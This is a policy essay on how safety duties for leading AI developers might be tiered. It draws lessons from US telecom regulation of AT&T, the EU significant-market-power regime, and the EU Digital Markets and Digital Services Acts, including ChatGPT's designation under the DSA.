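Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

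Suppose a leader reaches one of these limits three months before its rival, and each company needs five months to prove that its safeguards are good enough. The leader passes the limit after five months and the rival after eight, so the leader keeps its three-month lead. If the rival has prepared well and needs only one month, it passes after four months and takes the lead. Companies would then compete partly on how quickly they could make a model safe. If only the leader had this duty, the rival could pass the limit as soon as it reached it, without first proving that its safeguards were good enough.

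The limits need a measure of capability that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to the correct next token),

where "typical" means the geometric average. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one.

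Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay below the limit while its model became more dangerous.

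California's SB 27, the companion to AB 1, would use compute caps to slow development. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but capping it affects the race differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader plans to train a model with 2 × 10^28 operations and its rival plans to use 5 × 10^27. A cap of 5 × 10^27 for everyone would remove the leader's fourfold advantage while still allowing the rival to train its model as planned.

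The two companies would then be closer together, and the race model predicts that a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. The compute cap would offset this to the extent that it kept both from advancing quickly, but they would still compete to find better training methods, which the cap doesn't limit.

These limits work only if they bind every serious competitor. A state law can do little to restrain a Chinese developer that trains its models in China. A voluntary agreement could include foreign companies, but any of them could leave it, and American developers already face a lawsuit over their public support for a slowdown.

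### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which frontier developers would jointly cover whatever damages the responsible company can't pay. This would give the leaders a reason to care about their rivals' precautions.

The start-up from earlier has $200 million to lose and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a $50 billion attack. If the attack happens, the other developers have to pay the remaining $49.8 billion, so the start-up costs them an expected $49.8 million a year. The $15 million safety package would cut that by 80 per cent, or about $40 million. The other developers would therefore gain about $25 million a year between them by paying for the start-up's precautions.

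Whether anyone buys the package depends on how the bill is divided. A leader responsible for 40 per cent of the bill would save about $16 million a year, slightly more than the package costs, so it could sensibly buy the package alone. If ten developers each paid a tenth of the bill, each would save only about $4 million, so none would buy the package alone and they would have to agree to share its cost.

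The start-up still has a financial reason to be lax because the scheme doesn't raise the amount it can be made to pay. Shared liability therefore removes that incentive only if other developers can make the start-up change its behaviour or if it has to contribute more when it takes risks.

Friedman's suggested formula might not make a careless developer contribute more, because it uses training compute, model size and AI revenue, none of which falls when a developer improves its safeguards. If the start-up instead had to pay an annual premium equal to the expected damage others would bear, buying the package would cut that premium from $49.8 million to about $10 million. The package would then clearly be worth buying, but together with the premium it would take about $25 million of the start-up's $30 million revenue.

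If a strict duty let a careless rival overtake the leader, the leader could also end up paying for both its own precautions and part of the damage the rival caused. That would give it a reason to keep risky newcomers out of the market. If the rival were a foreign company outside the scheme, the leader might have to pay for accidents it could not prevent, or the victims might get nothing.

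## What asymmetric telecom regulation did

For decades, telephone regulators in the United States and Europe have imposed heavier duties on some companies than on their competitors. Most of these extra duties concerned prices and network access rather than safety, but they provide the longest record of what happens when a regulator singles out the market leader, and of how hard it is to decide when to stop.

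### The rules that applied to AT&T

Around 1980, AT&T controlled about 80 per cent of America's local telephone lines and earned about 90 per cent of long-distance revenue. MCI had begun competing with it in the early 1970s. In 1979 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates calls between states, opened its Competitive Carrier proceeding to decide whether newcomers like MCI needed as much supervision as AT&T.

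The following year, the FCC divided carriers, the companies that carry calls for the public, into dominant ones, which could control prices, and non-dominant ones, which couldn't. The FCC's *Policy and Rules Concerning Rates for Competitive Common Carrier Services* (1982) lists AT&T, Western Union, the satellite carriers and the independent local telephone companies as initially dominant, and describes how the rules for the two groups differed.

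| Subject | Dominant carriers | Non-dominant carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a price change | 90 days | 14 days |
| Evidence of costs | Extensive data | None required |
| Challenges to a new price | Ordinary review by the FCC | The FCC presumed the price lawful |
| New lines | FCC approval | General permission in 48 states, with a report every six months |

The FCC reasoned that a carrier without market power cannot overcharge for long because its customers will leave, so checking its prices would cost money and slow it down without protecting anyone. That is a good reason to exempt small telephone companies from price rules, but it doesn't apply to the most serious AI dangers. The risk that a small developer's model could help somebody attack a hospital gives its customers no reason to leave.

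The FCC later went further and barred non-dominant carriers from filing their prices. A federal court overturned that policy because the law gave the FCC no power to adopt it. AT&T then complained that MCI was not filing its prices, and in 1992 the court struck down the FCC's milder policy of letting non-dominant carriers choose whether to file. Congress did not give the FCC the power it lacked until 1996, according to the FCC's *Interstate, Interexchange Marketplace* (1996). A dominant company that dislikes a tiered system can therefore challenge its rivals' exemptions as well as its own duties, so a legislature that wants tiers should write the exemptions into the law.

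AT&T's price rules also changed. Until 1989 the FCC limited its profits to a fair return on its investment, a method known as rate-of-return regulation. The FCC then adopted a price cap:

permitted average price rise = inflation − X,

where X is a percentage that the regulator sets in advance. If inflation is 4 per cent and X is 3, the company may raise its prices by 1 per cent on average.

A price cap gives AT&T more reason to cut costs than rate-of-return regulation does. If AT&T cut the cost of a call by 2 cents under rate-of-return regulation, the FCC would eventually make it cut the price by 2 cents too. Under a price cap, AT&T would keep the 2 cents.

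### How AT&T stopped being dominant

The most important change came from an antitrust case. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a Justice Department lawsuit that accused it of using local lines to keep out long-distance rivals. The settlement also required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier "equal access". Before that, MCI's customers had to dial a string of extra digits and often got a worse connection. Afterwards, they could choose MCI once and dial normally.

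*Analyzing Telecommunications Market Competition* (Jamison, Berg and Jiang, 2009) reports that AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to 55.2 per cent in 1994. In 1991 the FCC removed the price cap from most of AT&T's business services. AT&T asked the FCC to reclassify it as non-dominant in September 1993, and the FCC took more than two years to agree.

The FCC decided that a large market share did not prove market power if customers could easily go elsewhere. Nobody disputed AT&T's evidence that MCI and Sprint could absorb 15 per cent of its traffic overnight without building anything. Within a year, AT&T's largest competitors could have absorbed almost two thirds by investing $660 million. As many as a fifth of AT&T's residential customers changed carriers each year. The FCC accepted that AT&T might have more money and better technology than its rivals,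 but didn't think those advantages alone let it control prices.

The commissioners voted 5–0 on 12 October 1995 to lift the price rules, over objections from MCI and Sprint, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *FCC Frees AT&T from Rules Regarding Long-Distance Tolls* (1995). AT&T could now change its domestic prices on one day's notice, and it no longer had to justify them with cost data or file several regular financial reports. It still had the duties that applied to every carrier, such as charging reasonable prices and giving notice before ending a service.

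The economist William Shepherd did not think a company with over half the market was ready for deregulation. He wanted the market to move from dominance to a tight oligopoly, and then to a looser one, before regulators lifted their controls. Shepherd and Graniere (1990) set out his view when AT&T still had more than 70 per cent of the market.

The FCC's broad definition of the market also made the decision easier. The agency treated all domestic interstate long-distance service as one market, including remote parts of Alaska where an AT&T subsidiary had a legal monopoly. AT&T argued that these areas brought in less than 0.05 per cent of the industry's revenue. The FCC kept the subsidiary's existing duties for the connections other carriers needed there.

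AT&T's rivals had a stake in keeping it regulated, because the longer it had to wait before changing a price, the more time they had to respond. *The Impact of Alternative Forms of State Regulation of AT&T* (Mathios and Rogers, 1987) cites research that found they had opposed virtually every price cut AT&T proposed after it agreed to the break-up in 1982. Challengers, like market leaders, can lobby for rules that restrict a competitor.

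The waiting period may even have helped the three big carriers keep prices high. In September 1995 AT&T still had to wait between two weeks and 45 days to change its rates, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Raising prices is less risky for a carrier if it can first announce the rise and see whether its rivals follow. In *Petition for Rulemaking to Reclassify AT&T Corp. as Having Dominant Carrier Status* (1997), the FCC acknowledged evidence that AT&T, MCI and Sprint had raised their basic rates in lock-step, and that AT&T's longer notice period may have made this easier. The FCC nevertheless refused consumer groups' request to reclassify AT&T as dominant, because it saw any coordination as an industry-wide problem.

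The FCC ended AT&T's price duties because competition had arrived, as it had intended. Safety duties tied to dominance in the same way would end once rivals caught up with the leading AI developer, just when more companies had dangerous models.

### Prices under heavier and lighter regulation

American states regulated AT&T's calls within their own borders, so economists could compare states with different rules. Of 39 states with competition on such calls, 28 relaxed their rules between 1984 and 1987, mostly by letting AT&T set its own prices below a ceiling. The other 11 kept rate-of-return regulation.

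Mathios and Rogers, two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, compared AT&T's prices in August 1987 for calls of ten different lengths. In simplified form, they estimated

1987 price = a + b × (1983 price) + c × flexibility,

where "flexibility" is 1 in states that had relaxed their rules and 0 in the others. Including the 1983 price guards against the possibility that states relaxed their rules because calls there were already cheap. The estimate of c was negative. Mathios and Rogers found that prices were 7 to 10 per cent lower in the flexible states.

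AT&T may have cut its prices more readily where it knew it could raise them again without seeking approval. But it might have cut prices in the flexible states anyway, as the two economists point out. Most of these states also still limited what AT&T could charge, so the result favours lighter price controls over heavier ones but doesn't show what happens when a state removes controls altogether.

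Burnstein (1998), in *Deregulation in the Post-Divestiture Long-Distance Telecommunications Markets*, studied that next step and reached a conclusion more favourable to the extra duties. When states stopped regulating rates, the market price rose by about 5 per cent. Calls between states also became more expensive after the FCC freed AT&T, and Burnstein attributes part of the increase to that decision. He measured market power with the Lerner index,

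(price − marginal cost) ÷ price,

where marginal cost is the cost of carrying one more call. AT&T's index was 0.64 and its competitors' was 0.34, so a dollar's worth of AT&T calls cost the company only 36 cents in additional costs. (Some of the remaining 64 cents had to pay for the network, so it was not all profit.)

Together, the two studies suggest that AT&T's customers did best when regulators capped its prices but left it free to charge less. Other research from the period is harder to use because the phone companies had a stake in the findings. The local companies wanted to enter the long-distance business, so they had reason to pay for studies that found too little competition there, while AT&T and MCI had reason to pay for studies that found plenty.

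Burnstein attributes much of the fall in interstate long-distance prices to equal access and to a steep drop in the fees that local companies charged for connecting long-distance calls. He finds no significant effect from the FCC's price cap on AT&T. The duties that made the biggest difference therefore applied to the owners of the local lines, which economists call a bottleneck because every long-distance company had to use them.

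Soon after regulators let the local telephone companies sell long-distance service, one of them bought AT&T and another bought MCI. The FCC had spent years supervising AT&T, the company with the most long-distance customers, but the local companies' control of the lines into homes gave them more lasting power. An AI regulator that watched only the most popular developer could similarly overlook a company that supplies all the developers with computing power or chips.

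Heavier duties can also end up on the wrong company as technology changes. In the early 2000s, American telephone companies had to share their lines with rival internet providers. Cable companies did not, even though they had more broadband customers. *The Empirical Case Against Asymmetric Regulation* estimated how customers responded to price changes and concluded that the two kinds of broadband competed in the same market and that the telephone companies had no market power in it. The FCC freed telephone companies' broadband from most of these duties in 2005.

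### Europe's test for significant market power

When European countries opened their telephone markets to competition in the 1990s, most had a former state monopoly that owned nearly all the lines. A 1997 directive on interconnection, the linking of one company's network to another's, presumed that any operator with more than 25 per cent of a market had significant market power and should carry extra duties. National regulators could depart from the figure in either direction.

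The 25 per cent test was simple but caught companies with no special power. If three mobile operators each had a third of the customers and competed hard for more, all three would pass the threshold. New directives, which applied from July 2003, replaced the presumption with a test equivalent to dominance in competition law. A national regulator must now complete several steps before it can impose the duties.

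It first defines the market by asking which services customers would accept as substitutes. The usual method is to imagine that a single company sold the service and raised its price by 5 or 10 per cent. If so many customers would leave that the rise would lose money, the market must be wider than that one service. The share of customers the company can afford to lose is

price rise ÷ (price rise + profit margin).

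If a service has a 40 per cent margin, a 10 per cent price rise becomes unprofitable once more than 20 per cent of customers leave (10 ÷ 50). If more than that share would switch to another service, the regulator should include that service in the market too.

The regulator then checks whether the market needs special rules. It does only if barriers to entry are high and lasting, the market isn't tending towards effective competition, and ordinary competition law can't deal with the problem adequately. The regulator assesses whether any company has significant market power only after this check.

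European courts treat a market share above 50 per cent, held for some time, as evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances, and the guidelines for telecom regulators do the same. Below 50 per cent, regulators have to rely more on other evidence, such as control of a network that would be hard to copy or the bargaining power of large customers. A falling share may suggest growing competition, but it doesn't rule out market power.

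Under this approach, AT&T's 55.2 per cent market share in 1994 would have been enough to presume it dominant. Yet the FCC found it non-dominant a year later, giving more weight to the spare capacity of AT&T's rivals. If an AI law used the word "dominant" without saying how much weight to give a large market share, two careful regulators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

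Even a very small company can have significant market power. Jamison and colleagues describe how Ofcom, the British regulator, analysed the fees that mobile operators charged for connecting incoming calls. Only a customer's own operator can complete a call to that customer, so Ofcom treated each network as a separate market in which its owner had a 100 per cent share, and capped the fees of every operator, including the smallest.

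### Choosing the duties and deciding when to end them

Once a European regulator finds significant market power, it must impose at least one duty from a menu, and the duty must suit the problem. The operator may have to:

- publish its terms;
- treat rivals as well as it treats its own retail business;
- keep separate accounts for its network;
- let rivals use its lines, ducts or poles;
- charge regulated prices.

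In serious cases, the regulator can make the operator run its network as a separate business.

The duties often work only in combination. Suppose an operator has to lease its lines to rivals but may set the price. It charges them €20 a month per line and sells its own broadband for €22. A rival with €5 of other costs per line would lose €3 a month on every customer if it matched that €22 price. The duty to lease lines doesn't help that rival unless the regulator also controls the price.

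The regulator must consult the public and send its draft to the European Commission, which can veto the market definition or the finding of market power. Under the current law, the European Electronic Communications Code, the regulator must normally repeat the analysis within five years. That is often enough for local telephone lines, which last for decades, but in AI the lead changed hands within three weeks in autumn 2026.

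The Commission also publishes a list of markets that regulators should examine. The list has shrunk as competition has grown.

| Year of the list | Number of markets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 18 | Covered many services sold directly to the public |
| 2007 | 7 | Removed most of those services |
| 2014 | 4 | Kept only services that operators sell to one another or to rival providers |
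| 2020 | 2 | Left local access to fixed lines, and dedicated connections used mainly for businesses |

National regulators can still regulate a market that is not on the list if it passes the same three checks on entry barriers, competition and the limits of competition law. The EU removed the fees for connecting calls from the list in 2020 because it was about to set one maximum for all operators. Every operator had the same kind of power, so a uniform rule was simpler than designating each of them.

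The Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026 to replace the Code, but the European Parliament was still considering it in late October. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, Stecher (2026) argues that a report by Michał Kobosko, the lead negotiator for the Parliament's industry committee, extends old telecom duties to new companies without good reason. Stecher wrote for a project of a trade association whose members include large technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding those duties.

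### Whether Europe's access rules discouraged investment

A rival that can lease the leader's lines can enter the market quickly and push prices down, but the leader may then build less. Suppose a new network costs €100 million and has an even chance of earning €160 million if demand is strong or €60 million if demand is weak. The average is €110 million, so the operator builds it. If rivals may lease it at cost whenever demand is strong, the operator earns only €100 million in that case. The average falls to €80 million, and the operator doesn't build.

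Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, looked for this effect among more than 70 operators in 20 EU countries over ten years. They scored each country by the number of legal measures that helped rivals use the leader's network. These measures led the former monopolies to invest less. The average new entrant also invested less, though entrants as a group invested more, presumably because there were more of them. Grajek and Röller put the total loss at about €16.4 billion over the ten years.

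Cause is hard to establish here because regulators may respond to investment as well as affect it. Grajek and Röller found no significant effect of regulation on investment until they allowed for this. They also found that after the former monopolies invested more, regulators made it easier for rivals to use their networks. An operator that expects this has less reason to invest. A safety regulator would create a similar problem if it raised a developer's duties each time the developer improved its safeguards.

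Deutsche Telekom, a former monopoly with a lot to gain from lighter rules, paid for part of the study. Grajek and Röller said in a 2011 presentation that the company had also initiated it. The study doesn't measure the benefit of lower prices, so it can't show whether the access rules did more harm than good.

Other economists found benefits. Lee and colleagues concluded in 2011 that access duties had sped up broadband adoption. In *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven used detailed local data from the United Kingdom and found that rivals leasing BT's lines increased the number of broadband customers only in the early years, but continued to improve the quality of service. Competition from cable companies, which had their own networks, raised both customer numbers and quality. Bouckaert and colleagues (2010), however, found that competition between separate networks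 encouraged adoption while competition over leased lines held it back.

Access rules thus seem to help most when a market is young, and to reduce investment somewhat because the leader has to share what it builds. A duty to test an AI model or protect it from theft makes the model more expensive, but it doesn't let competitors use it. The European evidence on investment is therefore a poor guide to the effects of safety duties. It would be more relevant to a law that made the leading developer give its rivals access to its models.

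### Emergency calls and network failures

Telephone companies also have safety duties, which are the closest parallel to duties on AI developers. Regulators have mostly applied these telecom duties to every operator.

On 15 January 1990, a fault in a recent software update made AT&T's long-distance switches shut down and restart repeatedly. About half the calls on its network failed over nine hours. Supporters of extra duties for the most widely used AI developers worry about this kind of failure, because AT&T had more than 70 per cent of the market. The next year, faulty software from a single supplier cut off millions of customers of several local telephone companies.

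The FCC responded in 1992 by requiring carriers with their own networks to report serious failures, whether or not they were dominant. It later extended the duty to mobile, cable, satellite and internet telephone companies. For most failures, the modern threshold depends on

user-minutes = users affected × minutes without service.

An operator must report a failure that lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches 900,000 user-minutes. It must notify the FCC within hours, or within a day for internet telephone services, and send a full report within 30 days.

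The rule sets the same threshold for every company, but large ones cross it more easily. An operator with 10 million customers crosses it if 0.3 per cent of them lose service for half an hour, while one with 5,000 customers crosses it only if all of them lose service for three hours. An AI law could use a similar measure for outages and bad advice, so that the most popular developers would have to report more incidents without regulators having to designate them. The measure would work badly for dangers that don't depend on how many customers a developer has, such as biological weapons.

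Rules on emergency calls are similarly broad. In the EU, every service that lets people call ordinary telephone numbers must connect them to the emergency number, 112, free of charge. In the United States, the FCC required mobile operators of all sizes to help emergency services locate callers, but allowed smaller ones more time. In 2002, it gave mid-sized operators until March 2003 to begin meeting the more precise location rules, and small ones until September 2003. The national operators had their own, generally earlier, timetables.

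The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, imposes security and incident-reporting duties on all providers of public telephone and internet networks, whatever their size, but subjects small providers to lighter supervision. The precautions each provider must take are proportionate to the risk and its size. Authorities can inspect medium-sized and large providers at any time, but normally investigate a small one only if there are signs that it has broken the rules. Maximum fines are also lower for small providers. An AI regulator with too few inspectors could likewise supervise small developers less closely.

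Some exceptions depend on a company's position. BT, the former British monopoly, has to keep public phone boxes in most of the United Kingdom. Since 2022 it has not been free to remove a box if the site isn't covered by all four mobile networks or has a high rate of accidents or suicides. Ofcom doesn't ask mobile operators to provide phone boxes at these sites. BT already owns the boxes, and someone who needs help there may have no other way to call.

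## What the European rules for large digital platforms did

The FCC took more than two years to decide that AT&T was no longer dominant. The European Union wanted a faster way to decide which websites and apps should carry heavier obligations, so in 2022 it adopted two laws that start from companies' own figures. People often confuse the two laws because both target very large services and apply to many of the same companies.

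The Digital Markets Act (DMA) protects competition by imposing duties on gatekeepers, the firms that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects users and the public from harm, and its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The DSA is the closer precedent for safety obligations that grow with reach. The DMA is more useful as evidence of how companies fight designation and how long enforcement takes.

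| | Digital Markets Act | Digital Services Act, top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep markets open to rivals and fair to business customers | Reduce harm to users and the public |
| Test | Company's size, its number of users and how long it has had them | 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Typical duty | Let phone owners install a rival's app store | Assess and reduce risks to children |
| Time to comply after designation | Six months | Four months |
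| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences | 6% |
| Number designated | 7 companies with 23 services (April 2026) | 28 services (August 2026) |

### Who counts as a gatekeeper

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the European market, run an important gateway between businesses and customers, and hold an entrenched position that is likely to last. Proving all three could take years, so the DMA presumes that a company meets each criterion if its figures reach set thresholds.

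| What the DMA presumes | Figures that trigger the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last one, with the service available in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched position | Both user figures met in each of the last three years |

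The service must also belong to one of the types listed in the Act, such as search engines, app stores, social networks or virtual assistants. A company that meets the thresholds has to notify the European Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it.

The company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that it is an exception. It has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The Commission can reject weak arguments at once. If the arguments are strong enough, it can open a market investigation, which should take about five months.

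Several popular services have escaped designation this way. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways despite their user numbers. After longer investigations it reached the same conclusion about Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing and Edge, and the social network X. It withdrew Facebook Marketplace's designation in April 2025. The Commission can also designate a service that misses a threshold, as it did in April 2024 with Apple's iPadOS, which had too few end users. It did so partly because those users were locked in.

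The two laws treat Bing differently. Its 119 million monthly users in the EU put it well within the DSA's top tier, which depends only on how many people use a service. But the Commission didn't consider it an important gateway for businesses, because that test is based on a service's market position relative to its rivals, and Bing is much smaller than Google Search.

### TikTok's claim to be a challenger

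ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued the Commission in November 2023 over its designation as a gatekeeper. According to Silicon UK's *TikTok Parent Loses Bid To Avoid EU ‘Gatekeeper’ Label*, the company described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Google and argued that regulating a newer competitor could protect the dominant companies the law was meant to restrain. Critics of tiered AI duties make much the same argument.

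The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 17 July 2024. It accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that TikTok had quickly consolidated its position and even strengthened it after Meta and Google launched rival video services, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU* explains. Under this ruling, a real newcomer could still argue that its position is not yet entrenched. The three-year test also exempts most newcomers automatically.

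The challenger argument should be even weaker in safety law, which is not meant to help challengers. The DMA is partly meant to help them, yet the court did not spare TikTok for having recently been one.

ByteDance appealed, and the EU's highest court heard the case in May 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) reports that ByteDance again argued that its business users had other options. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups may depend on TikTok even if many people use several services.

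In a non-binding opinion on 15 October, Advocate General Biondi, an adviser to the court, recommended dismissing the parts of the appeal that the court had asked him to consider. Under the standard he proposed for rebuttals, a company would have to show with a "high degree of plausibility" that it is not a gatekeeper, as Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. ByteDance had wanted mere doubts to be enough, while the Act's wording seemed to require near certainty.

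Apple's challenge took even longer. The General Court upheld the designation of its App Store and iOS operating system on 8 July 2026, 34 months after the Commission made it, and Apple could still appeal on points of law (Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). But neither lawsuit suspended the duties, which have applied since March 2024. An AI law could also keep its duties in force during lawsuits, so that a developer could not postpone safety tests for three years by going to court.

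### What the gatekeeper rules achieved in two years

The European Commission's first review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026), found that the Act had made digital markets fairer and more open to competition. More than 40 companies had built services on the data that users can now take with them when they leave a gatekeeper. Rival app stores had opened on Apple's devices. Makers of smaller browsers reported a surge in use after phones began to offer their owners a choice of browsers, and new messaging services could exchange messages with WhatsApp.

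These examples show that businesses are using their new rights, but not how far prices fell or how much market share the gatekeepers lost. The Commission was also assessing a law that it had proposed and now enforces. It acknowledged that two years was too short to see the full effects.

Enforcement had been slow. The Commission had opened seven investigations into suspected violations. Two ended in April 2025 with fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The Commission closed a third after Apple changed its practices. The other four were still open at the time of the review, two of them since March 2024. The Commission accepted that some gatekeepers had complied in ways that may delay or limit the benefits.

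Some gatekeepers told the Commission that the DMA was so expensive that it should be abolished or rewritten. Businesses the law was meant to help complained that gatekeepers sidestepped their duties, made technical access difficult and settled too much with officials in private. The Commission replied to the gatekeepers that lawmakers had expected the costs, which fall on a handful of very large companies and not on start-ups. It promised the other businesses more transparency. Its reply about costs is fair but incomplete, because the review gives no total for the costs or the benefits and so doesn't show whether the law was worth it.

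Many respondents also wanted the DMA to cover AI services explicitly, but the Commission declined to amend the Act. It argued that the Act already covers an AI tool built into a designated service, and that a separate tool might qualify as a virtual assistant, which is an existing category in the Act. The European Commission's *DMA Review* adds that the Commission will assess whether AI services need targeted changes later. This keeps the law flexible, but developers can't be sure whether a chatbot counts as a virtual assistant, a search engine or neither.

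The Digital Markets Act may help OpenAI. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals, and chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive it, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). OpenAI has the most users among AI developers but is a challenger in search, so a competition regulator may want to help it while a safety regulator wants to place heavier obligations on it.

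### How OpenAI counted its European users

Every online platform and search engine above a minimum size must publish its average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The Commission can designate any service with at least 45 million. OpenAI's count passed 45 million within a year of its first report.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
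| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

A six-month average lags behind a fast-growing service. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users in the first month and gains 10 million a month after that. Its average over six months is

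(20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60 + 70) ÷ 6 = 45 million.

By the time the average reaches the threshold, the chatbot already has 70 million users.

The figures for ChatGPT include only people who used its search function. The DSA counts someone as an active user of a search engine if they submit a query and see "information indexed and presented" in response. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) explain in *Between search and platform* that counting only search users is awkward because ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search the web, so users may not know which kind of answer they are getting.

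Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries. If every prompt had that chance of triggering a search, 95 per cent of the people who sent five prompts in a month would trigger at least one (1 − 0.54⁵), and OpenAI would count them. In practice, some people use ChatGPT only for writing or programming, and OpenAI would not count them.

Counting users is simpler than proving dominance, but companies will still litigate over it. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and hosts other sellers, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. It now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its own shop and 26.8 million for other sellers' offers. Zalando argued that only the second group should count, but the General Court rejected its case in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen the other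 sellers' offers. The same month, the court annulled the supervision fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had adopted its method of counting users in the wrong legal form.

### From the first count to the first duty

OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly users for ChatGPT on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission hoped to decide on ChatGPT's designation in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. It designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

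Designation therefore took more than ten months, even though the service had nearly three times the necessary users, and the duties will begin more than fourteen months after OpenAI published the count. ChatGPT search gained another 65 million European users in the meantime. The delay probably came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT legally rather than counting its users, because lawmakers had written the DSA before chatbots became popular.

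The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "hybrid service". Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", which makes it a search engine under the Act. A law written for AI models could avoid most of this delay by explicitly covering chatbots and specifying how to count their users.

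### Which conversations the law covers

The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook or YouTube. But platform law generally shields a company from liability for content its users upload, as long as the company doesn't know the content is illegal. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that applying this protection to a chatbot would imply that the model's answers came from somebody else.

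Under the search label, the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election. Stan reports that it may not apply if they go on to discuss whom to vote for, even though that conversation could contain just as much misinformation.

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform, partly because users can build custom versions of it for others. They also argue that even a model that answers from memory does much the same job as a search engine.

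In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Joan Barata, a specialist in online speech law, warned against defining "search" too broadly. He said only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense, and he wanted regulators to distinguish tools that help people search from those that write elaborate answers.

The wider reading is better for safety. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that some people were discussing suicidal plans with ChatGPT, and they were presumably talking to it more than searching the web. If the DSA covered only search, it would miss one of the harms for which a large number of users matters most. But OpenAI could reasonably object that the Commission counted only search users and then applied the duties to everyone else, so a court might reject the wider reading.

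### What OpenAI has to do

The DSA leaves the exact choice of precautions to designated companies. OpenAI must identify the "systemic risks" of its service, which include illegal content and harm to children, mental health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must then take reasonable measures to reduce those risks and let outsiders check the result.

- OpenAI must assess the risks at least once a year, and also before it introduces a function that is likely to have a critical effect on them.
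- It must adapt its product, its algorithms or its testing to reduce what it finds.
- An independent auditor must examine its compliance every year, at OpenAI's expense, and OpenAI must respond to the recommendations.
- Regulators can demand data, and researchers whom a national authority has vetted can request it to study systemic risks.
- OpenAI must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT, which began to appear in Europe in August 2026.

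The assessment that platforms must make before launching a new function comes closest to a safety obligation for AI models. It could apply, for example, when OpenAI gives ChatGPT a long-term memory or lets it make purchases. However, the company is the first to judge whether a change is important enough to require an assessment.

The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, based on its annualized revenue in late 2026, that would be about $2.4 billion, or 2,400 times California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

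Designated companies also pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervision, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide profit. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, so OpenAI may well owe no fee. Lawmakers who want the leading AI developers to fund their regulator would do better to base the fee on revenue or spending.

### The chatbots that remain outside

*ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first stand-alone AI service in the DSA's top tier. Claude, Gemini's separate app, DeepSeek and France's Le Chat were not on the list when the Commission added ChatGPT. A chatbot can be left off the list because it has fewer than 45 million European users, because its provider has not declared that many, or because the Commission has not decided that it is a search engine or a platform.

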